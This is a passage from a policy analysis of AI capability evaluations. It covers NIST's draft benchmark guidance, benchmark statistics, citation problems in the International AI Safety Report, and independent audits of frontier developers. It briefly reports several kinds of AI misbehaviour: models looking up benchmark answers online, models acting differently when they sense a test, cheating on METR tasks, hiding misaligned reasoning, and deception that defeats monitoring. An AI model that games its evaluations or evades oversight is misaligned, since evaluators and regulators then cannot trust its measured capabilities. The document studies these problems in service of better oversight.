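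Internet access can also affect results, because a model may find the answers online. When CAISI read the transcripts of its tests on the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, it found that two OpenAI models had used solutions from the internet, GPT-5 in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases for other models, so counting these as successes would have favoured OpenAI. Cutting off the internet prevents this kind of cheating but makes the test less like a real attack, since attackers can search the web.

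The International Network recommends debugging evaluations by starting with small runs and reading the transcripts, especially those of failed or odd attempts. A transcript can show that the model misunderstood an instruction, refused to answer, or gave a correct answer in the wrong format. Evaluators should also compare their scores with published ones and investigate any large difference, which may come from a degraded copy of the model. If there are too many transcripts to read, they can use another language model to search for problems, as long as they check its judgements against people's.

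Models can behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. This problem may not show up in transcripts, because a model may detect the test without mentioning it.

CAISI recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors in the final report and, as an "emerging" practice, releasing transcripts. CAISI has not fully followed its own advice, since its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 contains no results for individual tasks, though the draft only suggests that evaluators consider publishing them. For sensitive tests, an alternative would be confidential review of the kind that STREAM proposes.

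### Two meanings of a benchmark score

While the comment period was open, CAISI and another part of NIST published a companion report, NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises it. The report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (how well a model does on the benchmark's questions) from "generalized accuracy" (how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions).

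Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50. It will score 50% on every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no run-to-run error. But a different set of 100 similar items might include 45 or 56 that it can solve. Dividing the standard deviation of the item results, 0.5, by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, for its generalized accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

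The two errors depend on different things. If the benchmark has n items and the model attempts each one k times, then

standard error on these items = √(W / (k × n))

standard error for similar items = √((B + W/k) / n)

where B is the variance of the model's success rate between items, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. The table compares three invented models, each with an expected score of 50% on 100 items. The errors are in percentage points.

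| Model | These items, 1 attempt each | These items, 10 attempts each | Similar items, 1 attempt each | Similar items, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 50 items and never solves the other 50 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Solves 50 items 80% of the time and the other 50 20% of the time | 4.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Solves every item 50% of the time | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Running the test again doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the first model would score on similar items. That would take more items. For the last model, ten attempts at each item cut the uncertainty by more than two thirds. An evaluator who runs each item only once can't tell the three models apart, because all of them would score about 50%, with a standard error of 5 points under the usual formula.

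The distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy also affects comparisons between models. Suppose a second model always solves 54 of the 100 items, including 24 that the first model misses, but misses 20 that the first model solves. It is certainly better on this benchmark, but its estimated lead on similar items is 4 points plus or minus 13, which is too uncertain to show that it is better in general. NIST found pairs of real models whose benchmark accuracy may differ significantly while their generalized accuracy does not.

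A regulator therefore has to decide which kind of accuracy a threshold refers to. A rule that applies to any model scoring 50% on a named benchmark needs only the error on that benchmark's items, while one about a capability, such as the EU's "high-impact capabilities", needs the wider interval.

The NIST report also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the abilities of AI models and the difficulty of questions much as the item response theory behind CAISI's rankings does. NIST applied it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler calculations did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

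It also separates variance between questions from variance between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, their results varied more between attempts at the same question.

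The estimated difficulties can help identify questions that may be flawed. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong, but it isn't possible to tell which from the statistics.

### Reliability and the errors in τ-bench

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is the most detailed public comment on the draft. It argues that CAISI focuses too much on how often a model succeeds and too little on whether people can rely on it. The researchers, who study AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs.

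They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with rewordings, altered data formats and technical faults
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause

The first and last models in the table above show why consistency matters. Both score 50%, but a company could use the first on the 50 tasks it always solves and give the rest to people, which it could not do with the last. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task would succeed on all five of five attempts at a task only 17% of the time.

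Princeton University researchers found that among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. They call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, but the results are still good evidence that a higher score doesn't guarantee a more dependable model. They also found that agents often handled real technical faults well but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing the meaning.

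One of their benchmarks was τ-bench, which simulates customer service and contains known grading errors. The researchers found that these errors distort measures of calibration, the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the stored answer is wrong. When they repeated the analysis on a verified subset of tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

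Wrong stored answers can affect measured calibration more than measured accuracy. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks, reports 90% confidence in each, and solves 90, so its confidence is exactly right. Ten of the tasks it solved have wrong stored answers, so the grader records only 80 successes. Its measured accuracy falls by a ninth, from 90% to 80%. Calibration researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and the agent's score nearly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.17.

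The researchers asked CAISI to warn evaluators about this effect and to treat repeated attempts as a basic requirement. In the draft, the number of attempts is a setting that evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. The researchers also want evaluators to test reworded prompts, report the worst outcomes alongside the average, and avoid calling a capability reliable on the basis of a single run.

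To support the release of transcripts, they cite their own work, in which they used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores alone could not have shown. Their automated checker could make mistakes too, so people need to check its judgements, as the International Network recommends.

How much reliability matters depends on the decision. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision needs one that almost never fails. But when a developer is deciding whether a model could help with a cyberattack, even an unreliable model may be dangerous, because an attacker can try many times. CAISI's draft allows for both kinds of decision by noting that risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case, but the researchers want much more detail on how to measure reliability.

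### Discrimination, certification and lay readers

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups sent a joint comment, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed it. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), the groups ask for discrimination tests and for benchmarks specific to fields such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice. The tests would check whether otherwise identical people from different protected groups are treated differently, and whether a whole group has worse outcomes.

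The alliance had applied CAISI's draft to its own test of whether language models steer homebuyers to different neighbourhoods by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A test of general ability would not detect racial steering, even if it were carefully run.

The housing test's automated scoring also missed cases where a model had invented information or the prompt template had failed. The alliance found these only by checking the raw data by hand. It warns that the test would break if a company withdrew the language model that grades the answers. The letter contains no scores or error counts, so readers can't tell how common the problems were.

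Some of the groups' requests don't fit the document, because voluntary guidance can't require anything. Politics also makes the requests less likely to be adopted. The NIST presentation that mentions guidelines for federal agencies also lists the removal of references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's main AI risk framework. Testing whether a model discriminates against homebuyers is a narrower matter, but NIST may be reluctant to add civil rights requirements while carrying out that instruction.

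The Box Commons, a small organisation, points out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that insurers, regulators and certifiers increasingly use test results, although many of these readers don't understand confidence intervals or the limits of a particular benchmark. The same problem has come up with many other estimates. The organisation asks CAISI to explain how to write for these readers and when evaluators should repeat a test, since developers update their models. It also asks how the practices should change when a result decides whether a product gets a certificate. A certifier needs a fixed pass mark and an independent tester, which aren't essential for a company's internal test.

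No comment on AI 800-2 from a leading AI developer or a major evaluation organisation has been found. Some of them respond to NIST on related subjects. In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, welcomed NIST's plan for a broader standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. As of May 2026, Hugging Face's list of its submissions included comments on that standard and on an earlier draft about misuse, but none on AI 800-2.

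CAISI announced that it did not plan to publish the feedback, so developers and evaluators may have commented privately. Developers may also have had less need to comment. CAISI based the draft partly on its experience of testing models with leading US AI organisations, so those organisations could have influenced its methods before it published the draft.

### What a commenter can catch

In 60 days, commenters identified several serious gaps in the draft's coverage of topics including calibration, discrimination and readers without technical training. None of the comments corrects a specific capability estimate. A guide to methods contains few estimates to correct, but a comment period would probably reveal few errors even in a report full of scores.

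Suppose an agency published a score of 50% with a standard error of 5 points and invited comments. A statistician could ask which kind of accuracy the error refers to, and an expert in the field could object that the test covers only simple tasks. But without the questions, the results for each item and the transcripts, neither could tell that ten answers in the answer key were wrong or that the model had looked up three solutions online. The Princeton researchers could measure the effect of τ-bench's grading errors because they had run the benchmark themselves and had a verified subset to compare against.

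Public comment can still help catch errors by persuading an agency to release more data. If CAISI's final guidance more firmly recommended releasing results for each item, and CAISI followed it, outsiders could refit its estimates of models' abilities. Transcripts would also let them look for cheating and refusals. A request for data is therefore more likely to lead to corrected numbers than a general warning about benchmarks.

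### From comments to a revised text

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2, so it isn't yet possible to check whether the comments changed the text. The International Network's July 2026 guidance still cites the initial draft. For tests of agents, it refers readers to the Princeton group's paper on reliability. But it also treats the number of attempts as a balance between uncertainty and budget, an approach the group had asked CAISI to change. The Network's members could have found the paper without the group's comment, and they don't decide what CAISI will write.

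Even a final version might not show whose comments had changed it. CAISI warned commenters that their emails may be subject to public disclosure, but unless the comments are published as a collection, outsiders can compare the text only with those that commenters released themselves. If several commenters asked for the same change, outsiders would find it hard to tell which of them had persuaded CAISI.

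NIST was more open with AI 800-1, an earlier draft on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. After a first round of comments in 2024, NIST released a second draft and asked for more comments by 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page updated when the second draft appeared, listed two ways to respond, by email or through regulations.gov, a government site that normally makes comments public.

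Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) commented on the first draft in *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024). Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, objected to a recommendation that developers disclose detailed information about their safeguards, because the disclosures could give attackers a "roadmap". A second draft followed the first comments, but this does not show that any particular objection succeeded. SIIA's objection could also apply to transcripts of cyber or biology tests under AI 800-2.

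In August 2026, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, and took comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own purposes instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This resembles what the civil rights groups wanted, but NIST had been working on a broader testing standard since 2025, so their letter may not have prompted the draft.

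NIST told commenters on AI 200-2 that it may release their comments and that its staff may use AI to summarise them. Publishing the originals would let commenters check whether a summary had left out their main point.

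## How the International AI Safety Report cites capability estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The series began after governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the evidence. This second edition came out on 3 February 2026 and is meant for policymakers, many of whom will see METR's and Epoch AI's numbers there without reading the original papers.

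### How experts wrote and reviewed it

A team of more than 30 people, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and had full discretion over its content. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel. The EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, each nominated one panel member. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

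The reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about 30 civil society organisations. METR is on neither list, although its time horizon is one of the report's main measures of progress. People from some of the report's other sources did take part. Anson Ho of Epoch AI was in the writing group, and Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe, who co-authored the Virology Capabilities Test, were individual reviewers.

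The International AI Safety Report marks a source with an asterisk, as affiliated with the AI industry, if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. The asterisk is a useful warning, but the executive summary and the boxes of key information have no citations, so policymakers who read only those parts can't tell which claims rest on a company's account of its own model.

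The report describes its process only up to publication, so readers don't learn what happens if someone later corrects a source. The team has published interim updates, however. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too fast for a single annual report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources hosts copies of two updates. The *First key update* (15 October 2025) covers capabilities, and the *Second key update* (25 November 2025) covers safeguards and risk management.

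These updates add new evidence between editions rather than correcting old ones. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio describes the first one as a "snapshot" and a bridge to the next full report. The Australian pages also have an "updated" date of 1 June 2026, but readers can't tell from the date alone whether any number changed. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report was clearer about its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which it reissued two days later with a notice that there were changes and that the additional details were at the end.

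### The time horizon

The time horizon appears in several parts of the report, with slightly different values.

| Part of the report | 50% success | 80% success | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key developments | – | About half an hour, "reliably" | None |
| Current capabilities | Just over two hours | 25 minutes | Kwa and colleagues; a METR post from July 2025 |
| Capabilities by 2030 | – | 30 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
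| Technical supplement | 2.5 hours | 20–30 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |

"Just over two hours" probably refers to GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's old task set. But neither of the cited sources seems to contain that number. The best model in the paper by Kwa and colleagues was o3, at about 110 minutes, and METR's post came out a month before GPT-5. The value may come from METR's tracker page, with the paper cited for its method. The reference list also gives what appears to be an earlier title of the paper, without the word "Software", and doesn't specify a version.

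In the main text, Bengio and colleagues warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and that METR's tasks don't involve the incomplete information and limited resources of real projects. The summary, however, uses the word "reliably" for the same 80% success rate. The main text leaves out METR's uncertainty intervals and the fact that METR timed people who were new to the code.

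One sentence in the technical supplement doesn't fit METR's curve. It has models with a 50% success rate at 2.5 hours falling below 25% at four hours. If the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, METR's formula gives

β = ln 4 / ln(150/25) ≈ 0.77

p = 1 / (1 + (240/150)^0.77) ≈ 0.41

A model with a 2.5-hour horizon should therefore succeed about 41% of the time at four hours. A 25% success rate at four hours would require an 80% horizon of about 83 minutes, roughly three times the value in the report. The sentence may describe raw results on a few long tasks, but readers cannot tell whether it does.

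The February report uses evidence published before December 2025. It and the two interim updates of 2025 all predate the correction METR made on 3 March. The correction matters little for these numbers, because even the largest reduction METR reported, 20%, would only lower GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 1 hour 50 minutes.

New models quickly made the report's figures obsolete. In January, before the report came out, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, more than twice the report's highest figure. By the end of February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice the one for Opus 4.5.

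The choice of trend matters even more for the report's forecasts. The International AI Safety Report projects that AI systems could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. Starting from 30 minutes in November 2025, the horizon would reach about 70 hours in January 2030 at that rate. But on METR's old task set, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 8,000 hours by the same date, or four years of full-time work. Neither extrapolation is reliable over such a long period, but a policymaker who sees only the first will underestimate how uncertain the forecast is.

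Other official documents use different versions of the trend. AISI's May 2026 post cites a doubling time of 4.2 months based on METR's results, compared with seven months in the report three months earlier. The two trends probably cover different periods, but a reader who sees only the numbers might conclude that progress had suddenly accelerated or that one of them was wrong. Vanschoren's 2025 study for the European Commission also uses the time horizon, but it predates the March correction.

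In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox, apparently one of the report's core writers, explains the measure to policymakers. He gives the corrected 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 without mentioning the correction. He argues that the trend matters more than the latest value, which is sensible when the intervals are so wide.

Fox also projects week-long tasks in 2028 and year-long tasks in 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time only if a week means 168 hours. METR measures working time, and a 40-hour week would move the date for week-long tasks to early 2027. The report's phrase "several days" is ambiguous in the same way, since 70 hours is about three calendar days or nine working days.

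### The FrontierMath scores

Bengio and colleagues use FrontierMath as an example of rapid progress. They report that the best models scored under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini later reached about 25% and 20% in Epoch AI's tests. They cite Epoch's benchmark page for this, giving only the year 2025 as its date. They don't give a margin of error or the number of problems. They describe the benchmark as having three tiers, the hardest of which contains research questions, but by July 2025 Epoch was also testing models on a separate Tier 4 of research problems.

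The passage also leaves out that OpenAI, whose models got both of the higher scores, owned most of the problems. The asterisks can't show this kind of connection, because they depend on who published a source and where its authors work. Under that rule, Epoch's page correctly has no asterisk.

Four months after the report came out, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath and reported errors in 42% of the problems. If GPT-5 earned all its points on sound problems, its 25% score means it solved about 43% of them. The report's conclusion that models had improved quickly still holds, but GPT-5 may have been considerably better at mathematics than its score suggested.

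The errors also affect a forecast in the report. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI models would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems. If faulty answers were as common in that part of the benchmark, even a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored below 75% on the old version. Anyone checking the forecast in 2030 will first have to decide which version of the benchmark to use.

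SWE-bench Verified is in the same chapter's chart of benchmark scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it 20 days after the report appeared.

### Virology and hacking

According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 can outperform 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That figure is a ranking, though it could be mistaken for o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which was 44%.

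About three dozen experts took part, so 94% means that o3 beat roughly 34 of 36. If they were a random sample of virologists, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 82% to 98%. This is fairly solid evidence that o3 did better than most experts on these questions, but the questions don't require performing an experiment. The report cites the result as evidence that models can provide "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people usually gain in a laboratory. Two weeks later, Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial, in which novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it.

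Bengio and colleagues make a more misleading claim nearby, where they describe a "real-world uplift study" that found that AI substantially helped with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. The study was Anthropic's trial, in which small groups of contractors only wrote plans. The report criticises earlier studies for their small samples but doesn't give this one's sample size. The citation does have an asterisk, so careful readers can see that the evidence comes from a company.

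The International AI Safety Report gives two versions of its best-known cyber claim. According to the executive summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". According to the main text, it found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had added to real software for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The main text's version is the plausible one, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The agent also found some flaws the organisers hadn't planted, but those don't count towards the 77%.

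A box of key information adds that the result placed the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The main text doesn't mention this ranking, and it says the finalists used AI systems. The two numbers may come from different competitions.

The same box says that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Readers therefore need to know the December 2025 cut-off as much for statements about what AI can't do as for scores.

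### What a citation should include

The problems in these examples suggest what readers need to know about a capability estimate.

| Information | Problem in the report |
|---|---|
| What the number measures, and in what unit | 94% is a ranking, and "days" could mean 8 or 24 hours |
| Which model | "The most capable systems" probably means GPT-5 |
| The date and version of the estimate | The sources cited for the two-hour horizon don't seem to contain it |
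| The tasks and test conditions | In the summary, planted flaws became the flaws in real software |
| The uncertainty and sample size | The time horizons have no intervals, and the uplift trial has no sample size |
| Who the human comparison group was | METR's "experts" were new to the code |
| Who ran, paid for or owned the test | OpenAI owned most of FrontierMath |
| Where to find corrections | Readers of the February text can't learn of the one METR made in March |

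The report's sentence about time horizons reads, in part, that systems "achieve only 50% success on tasks lasting just over two hours". An updated edition could replace it with this:

METR estimated in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person who is new to the code about 5 hours 20 minutes (95% interval: 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes). METR based the estimate on the 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 set. On 3 March 2026, it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's tracker page lists later results.

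The full version is too long for an executive summary, where "about 5 hours (3 to 12), METR, January 2026" would be enough with a reference to it. The range and date still show that the estimate is uncertain and may be out of date. The summary would also need to give the 50% success rate nearby, since the 80% horizon is several times shorter.

### Wide review and fixed text

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". They also warn about contamination and about models that do better in tests than in real use. These warnings have held up much better than the scores, and conclusions of this kind benefit most from wide review. Governments that distrust one another's experts also have more reason to accept a text that their own nominees have checked.

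Reviewers can't be expected to find errors that the producers of an estimate haven't found, such as those in FrontierMath and METR's curve. But any reviewer who compared the executive summary with the chapter on cyberattacks could have noticed the two versions of the 77% claim. With more than 100 experts involved, perhaps nobody was assigned to trace each number in the summary back to its source.

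That job would need only a few people, who could continue it after publication. They could leave the reviewed text unchanged and keep a dated list of its estimates, noting when METR or Epoch changes one. Experts would still have to decide whether a new result changes the report's conclusions, but they wouldn't be needed to record a correction like METR's.

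## Independent auditors and the laws that call for them

People who review a published text can't check evidence that the developer has kept private. While preparing to release the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a modified version could become, because it can't recall the model once people have copied it. METR (2025) and other outside reviewers examined the method behind that estimate, which gave METR a closer look than a published text allows.

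### What METR saw at OpenAI

OpenAI let METR suggest more tests or ways to get better performance from the model only if the suggestions concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could act on them within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. It received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs, and then questioned the researchers at a meeting. The draft's preliminary results came from another model, o4-mini, so METR reviewed the method before it saw any results for gpt-oss.

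METR made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as highly urgent.

| Subject of the recommendation | Urgent ones OpenAI adopted | All those OpenAI adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model's best performance | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| More tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | – | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

METR's table adds up to eight adopted recommendations. According to METR, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports nine. The difference may come from an urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed.

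At least one capability estimate changed. ProtocolQA was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which the older o3 model had not beaten the expert baseline, so its score could affect whether a later model reached the High threshold. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. METR doesn't say who found the fault. The correction made the models look less capable, so outside scrutiny can also work in a developer's favour.

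The partly addressed recommendation asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. Without stated criteria, METR could judge whether OpenAI had looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities but not whether the results met the thresholds, so the review fell short of an audit.

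METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It writes that these conditions didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The comparison was about OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent matter METR considered unresolved.

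### Assurances that METR could not verify

METR also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. The assessment relied on some assumptions about the model's training that an outsider can't confirm from test results, so METR asked OpenAI about them in an "assurance checklist". In its summary, METR reports that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

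In November 2025, METR took the same approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of what OpenAI had told it. The right-hand column below is a suggested list of what an auditor would need to see.

| OpenAI's assurance | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Training records and tests of earlier versions |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The training objectives and the code that scores the model's answers |
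| It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results | OpenAI's own test results |
| It had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's internal tools and interviews with staff who use them |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Logs of internal use |

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, but checked what it could from outside. After reading failed runs, it identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting successful cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither result changed METR's conclusion that OpenAI's models were unlikely, within six months, to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on their own outside human control.

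That conclusion assumed that the trend would hold. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose either danger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, about three months after the report appeared, came close to the worst case for OpenAI, with a corrected METR estimate of about 12 hours. This doesn't refute the projection, which did not cover Anthropic.

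### Four levels of assurance

A reader who learns only that outsiders "reviewed" a model can't tell whether they spent three weeks with it or had free access to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through an online interface, and some internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
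| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper access to several systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews, for months | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, and any process or decision, for years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

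Brundage and colleagues consider their cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. In January 2026, they did not think anyone could yet audit at the two highest levels. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

For capability estimates, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests, while an AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's tests, which can expose selective reporting. If a developer ran N tests and misreported m of them, and the auditor repeats k chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one misreported test is

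1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the developer misreported four of 40 tests and the auditor repeats ten, the chance is 70%. If it misreported only one, the chance is 25%. Both figures assume that the developer has listed all 40 tests and had no say in which ten the auditor repeats.

An accurate audit can also mislead if it covers too little. A company may control its public model well while its staff use a riskier one internally, or it may change the filters and tools around a model after the auditor has left. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to attach conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when they no longer hold.

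### Standards for the auditors

AEF-1 is a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR (2025) lists it among the standards its staff contributed to. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch event, whose speakers included people from METR, SecureBio and RAND.

In applying the standard, which it helped develop, SecureBio says it asks for versions of a model with and without safeguards, and its public report lists which versions it had and whether the access was sufficient. It says it accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on condition of a particular result, and it discloses the funding. Developers see a report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable.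 If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether this affects the conclusions.

OpenAI's right to approve METR's gpt-oss post went further than SecureBio's rules allow. But a standard for evaluators can't compel a developer to give them access, so if SecureBio doesn't get the access it needs, it can only say so in its report. SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by promising to publish errata when it finds a mistake in a report or changes its opinion.

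*Audit Cards* proposes a template for the written report with six parts: who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For each part, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also state what would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model, and give readers a way to request corrections.

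*Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on this template, giving each part 0, 1 or 2 points. The average score was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how auditors were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports, including all those by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave no information on selection and payment. Independent evaluators thus did no better than developers at disclosing what bears on an auditor's independence. METR has since improved on this, and its gpt-oss review opens with a note about the nondisclosure agreement.

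### What the new laws would audit

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety policy, or whether its capability estimates are right. Most of the new US rules concern the first kind of check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main provision | Object of the audit |
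|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law's duties |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | The state designates verification organisations, which need the designation by 2028 | Nothing, unless a company volunteers |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Not specified |
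| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | The state can select up to five verification organisations for a pilot | AI systems, against risk standards set by the state |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months | Whether they are reducing catastrophic risks |

Illinois has the only audit requirement that is already law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause, which calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

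Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a cyber test before each release, then runs it and reports a score of 62%. An auditor could confirm this without noticing that ten of the stored answers were wrong. The audit would cover the estimate only if the auditor took compliance to include whether the test was sound. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Illinois audits more broadly, as covering assessments of catastrophic risk, so auditors may have room for interpretation. The law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but it doesn't specify who decides whether they are.

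California's two laws regulate auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Connecticut gives companies an incentive to seek verification by letting those that pass use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of the idea.

Another federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license organisations to audit frontier models twice a year. It would protect those organisations from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, it could affect the Illinois audits before they begin.

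On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so it may not check the capability estimates. The EU's Code of Practice addresses those estimates more directly, because it calls for outside evaluators to test the models.

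### Evaluators inside the company

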